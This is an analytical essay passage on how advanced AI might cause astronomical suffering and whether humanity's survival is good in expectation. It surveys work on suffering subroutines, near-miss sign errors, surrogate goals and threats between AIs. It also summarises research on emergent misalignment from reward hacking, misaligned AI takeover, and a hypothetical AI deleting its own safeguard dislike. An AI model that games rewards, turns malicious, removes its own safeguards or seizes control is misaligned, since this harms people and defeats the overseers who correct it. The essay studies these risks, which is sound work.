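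The Forum returned to the subject in April 2026 with a Better Futures Highlight Week, for which MacAskill reposted the supplement. Moorhouse worried that month about how such fractions sound, and the same worry applies to the ratios, since a society with a 90% shortfall could still be one in which everyone is happy and free. Someone who cares mainly about reaching such a society would put F much higher and so have less reason to move money away from survival.

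## How AI could lead to vast suffering, and what safety work does about it

MacAskill's comparison of survival and flourishing assumes that the average surviving future is better than extinction. Whether that is true depends partly on how likely advanced AI is to fill the future with suffering, and on how much anyone can do about it. Hardly anyone wants vast suffering, but AI safety work does not automatically make it less likely. Alignment makes some outcomes with vast suffering less likely and others more likely, and a few can happen only if alignment succeeds or nearly succeeds.

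Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts suffering risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental risk, it is a side effect of something an agent wants. For example, a company might train trillions of digital workers with a signal that works like pain, because they learn faster that way. An agential risk comes from someone who wants others to suffer, such as a dictator who makes digital copies of his enemies to punish them for ever. In a natural risk, no powerful agent causes the suffering. Animals on millions of planets might starve, fall ill and eat one another, as they do on Earth, with nobody there to help. If humans had brought the animals there while making the planets habitable, Baumann would class the suffering as incidental.

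Baumann worries least about natural risks, because there is no sign of life elsewhere and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. DiGiovanni is less sure, since billions of planets in the Milky Way may be able to support life, and some could have animals even if we see no civilisations. AI could help a future civilisation relieve such suffering. But settling space to help would also give that civilisation the resources to cause far more suffering than it relieved.

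### Superintelligence as cause and cure

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that an AI far more capable than any human could cause vast suffering or prevent it. Such an AI might become a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single agency that makes the decisions at the highest level of the world order. It could then prevent almost anything, including suffering that would have arisen without it.

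Some of that suffering could come from competition. Bostrom imagined an economy of digital minds that work without rest, and noted that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast depends on the economy happening to reward wellbeing. Competition can also leave groups in a situation none of them wants. For example, nearly everyone would gain if every country halved its armed forces and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has an incentive to do it. Suffering could also come from entertainment. Players of today's computer games each kill thousands of characters, and if future characters could feel, they might outnumber everybody else.

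Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes by how widespread the suffering is. In an astronomical suffering outcome, perhaps only a fraction of a huge population lives in torment, but their total suffering far exceeds that of all life on Earth so far. In a net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they do so over all of history. If 1% of a population of 10²⁰ lived in torment and everyone else were happy, there would be 10¹⁸ tormented lives but not a net suffering outcome. If 60% were unhappy for a million years and much larger happy populations came later, the outcome would be net but not pan-generational. The two net categories count lives and ignore intensity, so a mildly unhappy life counts the same as a life of torture.

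Since few people want any of these outcomes, Sotala and Gloor expect research on aligning AI with human values to make them less likely. DiGiovanni doubts that such research reliably lowers suffering risk. Much of the disagreement is about what alignment would achieve. Sotala and Gloor have in mind an AI that acts on the values most people share, whereas an AI that merely does what its developers or users intend could cause suffering if its user is cruel or careless.

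### Suffering as a by-product of misaligned AI

Misaligned AI would cause vast suffering as a by-product only if all of the following were true:

1. An AI whose aims differ from its developers' takes control of very large resources.
2. It uses them to run great numbers of worker processes, such as programs that control robots or solve parts of a problem.
3. Some of those processes can suffer.
4. Workers that suffer are the cheapest to build or run, or the AI has no reason to look for alternatives.
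5. Nobody is able to stop it.

Sotala and Gloor call such workers suffering subroutines. They think suffering might be useful because pain guides behaviour in a wide range of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. They also cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as flight, while positive emotions lead people to play and so build skills and friendships. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed for the job, and did not want them to gain resources of their own, might therefore build them to feel negative emotions but not positive ones.

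This stretches a theory about human emotions a long way. Evolution could only modify the nervous systems that animals already had, whereas an engineer could start from scratch. Pearce has argued that varying degrees of bliss could be enough to motivate a mind. It is also unclear how common the capacity to suffer would be. An indifferent AI would probably create huge numbers of sufferers by chance if very simple algorithms can suffer, but it might create few if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested.

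Alignment work lowers this risk by making the takeover less likely, and corrigibility would let people intervene if they noticed the suffering. The S and F model can understate this benefit because it assigns a value of about zero to a takeover by an AI with worthless aims. The Center on Long-Term Risk observed in 2016 that futures in which humans die out may differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. If that AI's workers suffered, the future could be worth much less than zero, and preventing the takeover would be worth correspondingly more.

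An aligned AI could still use workers that suffer. Sotala and Gloor imagine one that follows classical utilitarianism and takes Bostrom's estimates of the future lives lost to delay literally. It might send out robots that suffer rather than take the time to design better ones, because every second of delay would mean trillions fewer future lives. Simulations could also cause suffering, whether an AI runs them to study evolution, to predict its rivals or to work out what people value. DiGiovanni points out that whoever ran a simulation of natural selection might leave the suffering in to keep the results accurate.

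### Near misses

Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI that almost shared human values could be more dangerous than one whose only goal was to make paperclips, because its goals would concern minds for their own sake. He calls this failure a near miss. It would happen only if developers got an AI to care about sentient beings but got some important detail wrong, and the AI were powerful enough to create or preserve minds on a vast scale before anyone could correct it.

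In one of Tomasik's examples, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI's model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates brains with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In a more extreme example, the AI has a perfect description V of what humans value, but an error reverses the sign and it maximises −V. It would then fill every galaxy it could reach with whatever people think is worst. Tomasik hopes this case is unrealistic, and error-correcting memory and independent checks would make it less likely. But sign errors do occur, and DiGiovanni cites a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 to avoid text that people rated badly, until a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible.

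An AI could also learn its values from the wrong people. Sotala and Gloor note that some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. An AI that gave such attitudes too much weight could rank them above relieving pain.

Alignment research can raise or lower the risk of a near miss. Let p be the chance that it makes an AI care about sentient beings at all, and q the chance that an AI that does care has the details right. The risk of a near miss is then p(1 − q). With no research, p is zero and so is the risk. If moderate research gives p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the risk is 42%, and if excellent research raises both to 0.95, it falls to about 5%. These figures are illustrative, but they follow the pattern Tomasik describes. He compares it to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. More research lowers the risk only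 if we are already past the peak, and nobody knows whether we are.

The curve leaves out every other source of suffering, and Tomasik himself is unsure whether near misses are worse overall than ordinary misalignment. An AI that roughly understood human values might at least avoid causing the worst agony, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid simulating torture if the results were useful.

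Promoting concern for suffering could backfire for a similar reason. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain, a figure Tomasik uses only for illustration. Compassionate values could at most remove that millionth. If they also create a greater than one-in-a-million chance of a sign error that maximises suffering, they do more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. He still suspects that concern for suffering is valuable, especially among people who might study these problems, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI's goals.

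Better design could reduce the danger. In his 2017 proposal *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky calls outcomes "hyperexistential" if they are worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe filling with paperclips. An AI that maximises V, a full measure of human values, is one small change away from one that maximises −V, so he thinks early systems should not contain V. Instead, they would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects their operators had not approved. Reversing such a system's goal might be fatal, but it would not produce fates worse than death, because nothing in the system would identify which fates people consider worse. People labelling its training examples could use the same label, "bad", for death and for worse fates.

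Yudkowsky also considers a simpler safeguard, which he expects to fail. Developers could make the AI treat some harmless object, such as a sheet of paper with a particular string of characters on it, as the worst thing possible. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these sheets. But a capable AI might notice that its strange dislike is the only reason anyone would make such a sheet, and remove the dislike from its successors.

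The proposal to leave human values out conflicts with MacAskill's hope that advanced AI will have good values of its own. An AI with a deep understanding of what is good could be an excellent adviser, but after an unlucky error it could use that same understanding to make people suffer. The proposal is also hard to apply to language models, which learn from human writing and so pick up a great deal about what people fear most.

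Sotala and Gloor suggest a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that would take over if an AI's main goal failed certain safety tests. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and developers would have to make sure the AI switched goals when it should. Making "reduce suffering" the fallback would be risky, because rivals could then control the AI by threatening to create suffering.

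### Conflict and threats

Threats could lead to vast suffering if at least two powerful agents have different aims, and one can create suffering that another wants to prevent. They must then fail to reach an agreement, and the agent that made the threat must carry it out on a vast scale.

DiGiovanni argues that very intelligent AIs could fight each other, although both sides would usually be better off with a deal, because the familiar causes of war between rational humans would apply to them too. Suppose two AIs have to divide 100 galaxies. One thinks an equal split is fair, while the other wants 70 because it represents 70% of the population. If each has committed itself to fight for what it considers fair, they will fight, even though many peaceful divisions would have been better for both. Hidden information can have the same result, because an agent may overstate its strength or gamble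 that its opponent is bluffing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this danger as the problem of threats, and it weakens their hope that groups with different values could reach a good future through trade. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if some groups carry out their threats, they could bring about the outcomes other groups most want to avoid, and the future could be worse than nothing. Both trade and threats depend on several groups having power. A single world government would have no rivals to threaten it, though it would be more dangerous in the wrong hands.

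One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal, which Baumann set out in 2018. Developers give an AI an extra goal so that threats target something harmless. Suppose an AI would give up ten galaxies to prevent the torture of a trillion minds. Its developers make it equally willing to give up ten galaxies to prevent the creation of some useless object. A rival could then threaten to make the object instead of threatening torture, and would lose nothing by doing so because the AI would be just as likely to give in. If the rival carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. Yudkowsky's sheet of paper would work the same way, and he mentions extortion as one reason for having it.

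The rival has to believe that the AI really cares about the object, and making the object must be no harder than carrying out the original threat. The AI must also keep the surrogate goal. Yudkowsky's worry that an AI would remove its artificial dislike applies here too, though perhaps less strongly. If the AI expected to be threatened anyway, it would have a reason to keep the surrogate, because without it rivals would threaten living beings again.

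Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a way of delegating decisions that leads to an outcome every party prefers to what would otherwise have happened. Other researchers are looking for bargaining procedures that AIs with different ideas of fairness would all have reason to adopt. Others are studying programs that can read each other's code, since these could agree to cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return.

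The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun drafting policies for AI companies that would make advanced systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. It has also studied why the systems might not use them by default, and when promoting them could backfire. The field is very small. The center's executive director and a research director left during 2025, and it was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget.

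AI systems might also harm others out of malice, with no concession to gain. The center's researchers contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to act maliciously in general. They also found the effect after training on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The center led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. Anthropic found that this technique prevented the misalignment that reward hacking can cause. The center is also concerned about spite, but has not yet published its work on whether training in games where one player's gain is another's loss makes models spiteful. Misbehaviour in today's language models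 is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would treat its rivals, but it suggests that malice can arise in an AI without anyone intending it.

Alignment work that prevents malice lowers the risk. But aligned AIs could still fight, since two systems could each obey a different government perfectly and go to war. Alignment may even make threats worse, because a rival would coerce an AI that cares about people by threatening people, rather than by threatening to destroy paperclips, as it would with an AI that wants paperclips. On the other hand, DiGiovanni thinks unaligned AIs might be especially willing to start conflicts. Coordination between AI companies could also help, because separately trained systems may have incompatible standards for bargaining.

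### Cruel people with obedient AI

A sadist who controlled a very powerful, obedient AI could cause vast suffering if nobody else was strong enough to intervene. The sadist would also need the technology to create victims or keep them alive, and their regime would probably have to last a long time.

Sadism is rare, but DiGiovanni points out that it tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and people with these traits may be unusually eager for power and good at getting it. The wish for retribution is much more common. Many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and Tomasik notes that many Christians and Muslims have regarded eternal torment as just. A regime that held such a view could use advanced technology to keep prisoners alive and in pain indefinitely.

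Vast suffering could occur even without a dictator. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that gives every living human a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think some owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty. If eight billion people each received a galaxy, and one in a million was a sadist, sadists would rule 8,000 galaxies. Plans to divide space among groups that are free to live as they like therefore need at least one rule that applies everywhere, and someone able to enforce it.

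Alignment work raises this risk if it makes AI more obedient without limiting whom it obeys. A dictator could rule through an aligned AI but would probably lose control of a misaligned one. Corrigibility doesn't help when the person correcting the AI is the one who would misuse it. But developers can train models to refuse cruel orders, and the safeguards that Forethought recommends against AI-enabled coups would help keep powerful systems away from sadists. DiGiovanni adds that AI companies should improve their security against hackers and strengthen their internal checks and balances. This may be easier than influencing AI systems' goals, since people's behaviour is easier to predict.

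### Values that leave the victims out

AI that faithfully served ordinary people could also cause vast suffering. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) divides AI-driven suffering into three categories: human misuse, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. Leighton and Veldran argue that AI governance has largely overlooked the risk of suffering, and that flawed values need particular attention. An AI that adopted society's present values might expand factory farming, spread wildlife to other planets, or create digital minds that suffer.

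For this to happen, alignment has to succeed in giving an AI the prevailing values, and those values have to give little weight to animals or digital minds. Creating such beings in bad conditions must also serve some purpose, such as producing cheap food or labour. Finally, the values have to become hard to change, either because people have lost control of the AI or because they see nothing wrong.

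Leighton and Veldran's list of harms also includes unemployment and addictive products, which are serious but far short of astronomical suffering. The best evidence that people could tolerate something much worse is how they treat farmed animals now. Sotala and Gloor cite an objection from the writer Ben West, who says people are "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells became cheaper than factory farming, the same laziness would end the cruelty, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves. This is a reasonable hope for farmed animals, but a weaker one for digital minds, since nobody knows whether the cheapest ones would be content. West acknowledges that the desire for efficiency could lead to game worlds full of characters that suffer.

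Alignment alone does little to lower this risk and may raise it, because the suffering comes from the values an aligned AI would carry out. An AI with ordinary human values might still be better than a misaligned one that created suffering workers without limit. Corrigibility helps more clearly, because people who came to care about digital minds could tell the AI to stop.

Institutions can also try to correct the values. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes judging existing plans for AI governance by how well they reduce suffering. Most of these plans aim at security, economic stability or the prevention of catastrophe. An analysis on the center's website found that AI governance systematically leaves out animals' interests, and that animals are rarely mentioned, usually as resources or as part of an ecosystem. Leighton and Veldran ask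 policymakers to assess how AI systems affect suffering and to cooperate internationally based on compassionate values. Requiring an assessment by law is easier than requiring compassion, but assessing the suffering of digital minds would require a way to tell whether they suffer.

Wider moral concern could also do harm. DiGiovanni warns that people who come to value animals or digital minds may want to create more of them, and that some would have miserable lives. A near miss would be worse if the AI had learned to care about a wider range of beings.

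### Mistreating AI in order to align it

Aligning AI could itself cause suffering. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that if an AI merits moral consideration, the usual ways of making it safe could easily wrong it. The paper counts any AI that, given the evidence, has a non-negligible chance of having interests of its own. Developers may confine such a system, watch it constantly and alter its goals, each of which would normally be wrong to do to a person.

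Their main example is Emma, a digital mind that a company creates in 2080 from scans of thousands of human brains. At first she is an incoherent mixture. Engineers adjust her by trial and error, and her mind comes to resemble that of someone dreaming or psychotic after the computational equivalent of several million years of biological processing. After roughly another million years she can think coherently, and her abilities trigger safety rules that require adversarial testing in a secure virtual world. A million years is 12,500 lifetimes of 80 years, so if Emma could suffer during even part of this process, developing a single system could involve a great deal of suffering.

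Bradley and Saad use Emma because people find it easier to judge the treatment of an individual than that of a population. They apply the same concerns to advanced systems that may soon follow today's language models, and conclude that, until these problems are resolved, there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning AI that merits moral consideration. They don't recommend creating unaligned AI instead, nor do they claim that ethical alignment is impossible or even unlikely.

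The argument is strongest for emulations of human brains, which would probably dislike much of what humans dislike. It is harder to say what a successor to today's language models would object to, if anything. But since running such systems costs far less than developing them, companies would have a reason to sell enormous numbers of copies, which could make harmful methods normal on a very large scale. Knutsson (2025) points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that reducing one risk may increase another, and here work that prevents an AI takeover could harm AI systems.

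### How likely these outcomes are

Published judgements about the probability of vast suffering are vague. Sotala and Gloor describe suffering risks as comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, but they give no figure. They base their judgement of the probability on the several plausible ways such suffering could arise. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Sotala said that some of his colleagues thought extreme suffering might be more probable than extinction, though this depended on many assumptions. DiGiovanni, by contrast, says the worst suffering risks seem much less likely than human extinction. The two views may be compatible. A future in which 1% of a vast population suffers terribly would count as a suffering risk for Sotala and Gloor, and is much easier to imagine than one in which a powerful agent causes as much suffering as possible.

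Critics can fairly call the scenarios speculative. Baumann says that all his examples together might account for only a small fraction of the risk, because we may be unable to foresee the rest, just as medieval scholars could not have foreseen the atomic bomb. He also warns that a vivid scenario can seem more typical than it is. But he argues elsewhere that some suffering risk may be reasonably likely even if each scenario is very unlikely. If there were 20 independent scenarios, each with a probability of 0.5%, the chance that at least one would happen would be about 9.5%. However, many of the scenarios are not independent, because they all assume that digital minds can suffer. However many such scenarios there are, their combined probability cannot be higher than the probability that this assumption is true.

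Even if the risk is substantial, it may be impossible to tell which actions would reduce it. DiGiovanni proposes focusing on events that could soon put the world into a lasting state, such as the arrival of an AI that can preserve its own goals, because this requires fewer predictions about the distant future. We would still have to judge which lasting states would lead to more suffering.

Another reason for doubt is that people want good things for themselves and often for others, and very few want suffering for its own sake. But several of the AI scenarios do not require anyone to want suffering. Sotala and Gloor also argue that undirected change tends to be bad for people, because a good outcome usually requires many things to go right, while a bad one may require only a single failure. They add that bad events affect people's minds more strongly than good ones. As counterevidence, they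 cite a study that found slum-dwellers in Calcutta were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect, though people can be satisfied with their lives and still feel a lot of pain.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, gives a more specific reason for optimism. Future civilisations may build computers that produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If the two are equally efficient, even a slight tendency towards benevolence will leave more pleasure than suffering. For example, if 1% of resources went to pleasure and 0.1% to suffering, there would be ten times as much pleasure as suffering. This is a good reason to doubt that suffering will exceed happiness overall, unless a singleton without compassion prevents anyone from creating such pleasure. But 0.1% of a civilisation's resources could still produce suffering on an astronomical scale,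 and the same technology would give extortionists a powerful threat.

Vast suffering could last even if the beings enduring it would rather die. Sotala and Gloor cite voluntary euthanasia as evidence that some lives are worse than death, but a being can choose to end its life only if it understands that it can die and has the means to do it. Farmed animals don't meet these conditions, and the owner of a digital mind could give it no way to stop, or could restart it from a saved copy. An employer might also replace digital workers that deleted themselves with copies of workers that had not, until only those that would never do so were left. A legal right for digital minds to end their own existence would help only if someone enforced it against their owners, and minds that developers had designed to fear death might never use it.

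## Whether survival is good in expectation

Preventing extinction improves the long-run future only if that future is better than none. MacAskill assumes that it is when he compares survival with flourishing, as does Bostrom when he argues for preventing extinction. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) guesses that over 90% of the longtermists he had raised the question with had never considered it.

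### The case that the future is worth saving

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, defend the assumption for extinction from causes other than AI, such as pandemics. They take it that adding a being with a good life makes the world better and adding one with a bad life makes it worse. The rest of their case has five main premises:

1. Our descendants will tend to want for others what we would want after careful reflection.
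2. They will have the technology to act on those wishes, so the future will probably contain more good than bad.
3. If humans die out, other beings may settle space instead, and may do it worse.
4. Human settlers could relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere.
5. Work against extinction also prevents smaller catastrophes and encourages cooperation.

The premises about other settlers and about relieving suffering matter most to readers who expect a human future to be bad on balance. DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that the case for survival being good in expectation is not robust. He argued that it is uncertain enough whether survival is good or bad that longtermists have better things to work on, but he did not claim that survival is bad on every reasonable view.

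Whether the future is good depends heavily on our descendants' preferences. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future people to be better informed and more rational than we are, with more time to think about ethics. DiGiovanni accepts most of this but points out that people can know more about ethics than we do and still produce a future that is bad overall. Any civilisation that lasts will probably consist of beings who want to exist and spread, because those who don't will leave fewer successors. Beings with these desires may therefore think life is worth its suffering even if it isn't.

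People generally want good things more than bad ones, and technology gives them more power to get what they want. Anthis lists this among the main reasons for optimism, but he notes that the two largest sources of suffering on Earth today, factory farming and life in the wild, are arguably unintended. Good intentions may therefore do little for beings nobody is thinking about, unless kinder methods also become cheaper, as West hopes they will for farmed animals. DiGiovanni adds that a person in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large rise in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because industrial animal farming was still to come.

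The historical record is also mixed. Violence, disease and poverty have declined, but Anthis cites an American survey in which reported happiness has hardly changed since 1972. These declines may continue if most future minds can protect their own interests, but they are a poor guide to the treatment of small digital minds owned by others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that powerful people who deliberately shape such minds will make more of them happy than miserable. That is plausible where someone cares how the minds feel, but it gives no reason for optimism about minds that people create only to do work.

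DiGiovanni also finds a tension in what many longtermists believe. They hold that a very good future needs many ingredients, such as freedom, variety and friendship as well as pleasure, but that intense pain alone is enough to make a future very bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that a world of intense but mindless pleasure may be good but not very good, while a world of nothing but intense physical pain is terrible. If Hurka is right, a future that falls short of the ideal may contain little of value and a great deal of suffering. The product model of value implies something similar, because one failure can remove most of the good without removing any of the bad. The expected value could still be positive if the rare excellent futures were good enough.

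Anthis scored the arguments on both sides and combined the scores by several methods, using his own estimates and other people's. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often different methods produced each result, not the probability that the future will be bad. The arguments also overlap, and Anthis advises readers to be very sceptical of all such estimates. His result is useful mainly as evidence that one informed person's answer can depend on how the scores are combined.

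### The option to stop later

One argument for preserving humanity, even if we don't know whether its future will be good, is that extinction is irreversible, while a surviving civilisation can learn more and change course, or even decide not to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely little on this argument, but Anthis found it in the advice of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose careers.

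He objects that an option is valuable only if the people who hold it will use it well. The main worry about the future is that humanity will not use its options well, so an argument that relies on good use assumes what it needs to prove. The people in charge of a future full of suffering would often be the ones who caused it or didn't care about it.

Stopping would also be difficult, because self-copying probes might be impossible to recall once they had left for other stars. DiGiovanni makes the same point about a civilisation that came to give suffering more weight only after it had begun to spread. Still, Anthis concedes that living civilisations can take many more forms than dead ones, so someone who wants to keep many options open has some reason to prefer survival. This argument is stronger for someone who expects to influence the decisions soon after a narrow escape than for someone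 who must trust strangers a thousand years from now.

### What would happen without humans

Extinction would not necessarily leave space empty. Even if a human future would be bad, preventing extinction could be good if it kept out someone worse. DiGiovanni gives a simple test. Let p be the chance that nonhumans settle space if humans die out, and let x be how many times worse their future would be than ours. If the human future has value −H, then extinction has an expected value of −pxH. Survival is better only if

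x > 1/p

If p is 50%, the nonhuman future must be more than twice as bad as the human one. Another species would need millions of years to evolve on Earth, and aliens might need billions of years to arrive, so either would reach less of space than humans could. If they could reach only 80% as much, their future would have to be more than 2.5 times as bad per unit of space.

Nobody knows x, because we have seen only one species that might settle space. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to foreigners and, in part, to animals. They have also committed genocide and built factory farms. Aliens that evolved under similar pressures might be much like us.

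Selection could make the civilisations that spread furthest less compassionate than average, because preventing suffering sometimes requires expanding more slowly or giving up resources. But humanity would face the same pressure if it tried to spread quickly, so this is not clearly a reason to prefer humans to aliens.

Wild animals are another reason to want humans to survive, since only a technological civilisation could relieve their suffering on purpose. DiGiovanni calls this one of the strongest considerations for survival on a suffering-focused view, but doubts that people would do it. Many environmentalists would resist, and settlers might take wildlife to other planets or simulate it. He considers a one-in-a-million chance that humans fill a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife. In expectation, that is one Earth's worth of wildlife, about as much as extinction would leave behind.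 With these figures, survival would be worse for wild animals unless humans also reduced suffering on Earth, and a higher chance or more planets would make it much worse.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that humans would also help suffering beings on other planets. They estimate that future people will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on aims directly opposed to what we would want on reflection. DiGiovanni thinks we should assume a ratio of at most 10 to 1, because people who think they are helping may create more life, including more suffering life. If their other figures stay the same, a ratio of 10 to 1 means that humans would cause more suffering than they relieve. Because changing one guess from 40 to 10 reverses the conclusion, the estimate is weak support for either side.

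The remaining premise, that work to prevent extinction has good side effects, is easier to accept, and Forethought makes a similar case for preventing disasters that leave survivors. But DiGiovanni points out that people who value cooperation could promote it directly, and that the best way to prevent total extinction is often not the best way to prevent smaller disasters.

### How much weight suffering would need

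People who agree about all these facts can still disagree about whether survival is good. On Forethought's scale, where extinction is worth 0, suppose that survival gives a 90% chance of a future worth +0.12 and a 10% chance of one worth −0.08. The expected value is

0.9 × 0.12 − 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.108 − 0.008 = +0.10

Now suppose that someone counts the bad outcome w times as heavily. The expected value becomes 0.108 − 0.008w, which is zero at w = 13.5. Anyone who gives the bad outcome more weight than that should think extinction better than survival in expectation, if nothing else matters.

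The threshold is lower if the good future also contains suffering. Suppose its value of +0.12 consists of 0.13 of happiness minus 0.01 of suffering, and the bad future contains only suffering. With equal weights, the expected value of survival is still +0.10. But expected happiness is now 0.117 and expected suffering is 0.017, more than half of which comes from the good future. Survival therefore becomes bad in expectation once suffering counts about 7 times as much as happiness.

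If people recognised half of the bad futures in time and ended them painlessly, the threshold would double from 13.5 to 27. This calculation expresses the disagreement about option value in numbers. Anthis objects that we have little reason to expect people to succeed so often.

Althaus and Gloor state the general rule that reducing extinction risk is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is higher than the ratio at which one would accept suffering for the sake of happiness. They reported in 2016 that some prominent effective altruists had privately put the expected ratio at a million to one. At that ratio, even someone who counted suffering a thousand times as heavily as happiness should welcome survival. Althaus and Gloor thought the estimate far too high, given how little anyone knows about the distant future.

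### Views that give suffering extra weight

Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally has to accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion. One possible world could have ten billion people whose lives are each worth +100, for a total of 10¹². A second could have a hundred billion people living in torment, each at −100, and 10¹⁶ people whose lives are barely worth living, each at +0.01. The second world's total is 10¹⁴ − 10¹³, or 90 times the first's. Adding up welfare therefore makes the second world better, which DiGiovanni and many others find very hard to believe.

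Multiplying suffering by a fixed number does not avoid the conclusion. If suffering counts a thousand times as much, slightly more than 10¹⁸ barely good lives are enough to make the second world better again. The quantity being multiplied is also hard to define. Anthis sees no natural unit of welfare, so he sets one unit of happiness equal to one unit of suffering. A claim that suffering is ten times as important makes sense only if we can already tell when an amount of happiness equals an amount of suffering.

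On a strict lexical view, preventing any suffering takes priority over creating any amount of happiness. This view avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The main objection is that it implies that a world of billions of blissful people, one of whom once had a headache, would be worse than an empty world.

On a threshold view, only suffering above a certain intensity, such as torture, has this priority, and happiness can make up for milder pain, such as headaches. The usual objection starts with one person in agony and replaces that person with a thousand people whose pain is very slightly milder. That seems worse. Repeating the step often enough leads to a vast number of people in mild pain, and if each step made things worse, this outcome must be worse than the original agony. A defender of the threshold has to say that at some step, a tiny drop in intensity matters more than any increase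 in the number of victims.

Threshold and lexical views also have trouble with small probabilities. If no amount of happiness can make up for torture, someone who maximises expected value should prefer a dull but safe world to a near-utopia with a one-in-a-trillion risk of one person being tortured. DiGiovanni accepts that this is counterintuitive but argues that symmetric views have the same problem. On those views, a tiny chance of a sufficiently wonderful experience could justify filling a world with lives of pure agony. He is right that symmetric views have no satisfactory answer to this, but that does not make the threshold view's answer any better.

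Other people reach similar conclusions because they believe we have strong reasons not to create miserable people but no comparable reason to create happy ones. Many people find this asymmetry intuitive, but it makes happy lives hard to compare with each other. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or a different child with a much better life. If creating either child is exactly as good as creating none, then the two children's lives must be equally good, which is false. Defenders can reply that creating a happy person is permissible without being equal in value to creating no one, but then they need a more complicated theory of value.

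Some writers argue that the intuitions on one side or the other are unreliable. People may underrate vast amounts of happiness because they cannot imagine large numbers. They may also think life is worth its suffering because evolution favoured animals that kept trying to survive. Neither explanation settles much, because our horror of intense pain also has an evolutionary origin.

A person unsure which view is right could average the weights they give to suffering. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord write in *Moral Uncertainty* that some plausible views give relieving suffering more weight than promoting happiness and others give them equal weight, but that no reasonable view gives relieving suffering less. An average should therefore give suffering at least some extra weight. If someone is evenly split between equal weights and a weight of 30, the average is 15.5, which is enough to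 make survival bad in the example above. But this method assumes that the two views measure value on a common scale, and the earlier comparison of theories about utopia showed how much the result depends on the choice of scale.

### How these views order priorities

Some people who prioritize reducing suffering in practice do not hold a suffering-focused moral view. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, distinguishes upside-focused views from downside-focused ones, which in practice imply that we should mainly make bad things less likely. Whether a view is downside-focused depends on facts as well as values. A person who counts happiness and suffering equally could be downside-focused if vast suffering were easy to prevent and vast happiness very hard to create.

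Gloor considers pandemics, nuclear war and misaligned superintelligence both as causes of vast suffering and as events that might prevent it. He thinks that, on downside-focused views, preventing extinction is unlikely to be good but AI alignment probably is, though its results could vary enormously. The two differ because a pandemic that killed everyone would probably leave nearby space unsettled for a very long time, so preventing it makes settlement, and the suffering that could follow, more likely. A misaligned AI would probably settle space anyway, so alignment research mainly changes who settles it, and may make that settler less likely to cause suffering.

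DiGiovanni is less confident that humans would be the better settlers. He suggests, very tentatively, that a misaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans, partly because an AI with no interest in minds would have fewer reasons to create them. If so, someone who cares only about suffering would have little reason to prevent AI takeovers in general, and should concentrate on the particular failures that lead to torment.

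The same person still has to compare those failures with other risks. Suppose that vast suffering is 100 times less likely than extinction, and that the same effort would remove a tenth as large a share of its risk. The suffering would then have to be 1,000 times as bad as extinction to deserve equal effort. On a strict lexical view it is that bad, but someone who gives suffering only moderate extra weight would agree only if they thought the worst futures were far worse than the best ones are good.

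It is also unclear whether humans or AI are more likely to cause the worst outcomes. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) agrees with supporters of a pause in AI development that avoiding horrific AI-controlled outcomes is extremely urgent. But he thinks avoiding horrific human-controlled outcomes is about equally urgent, since humanity's present course is not reassuring either. He therefore doubts that pushing for a pause is the best way to reduce the worst risks.

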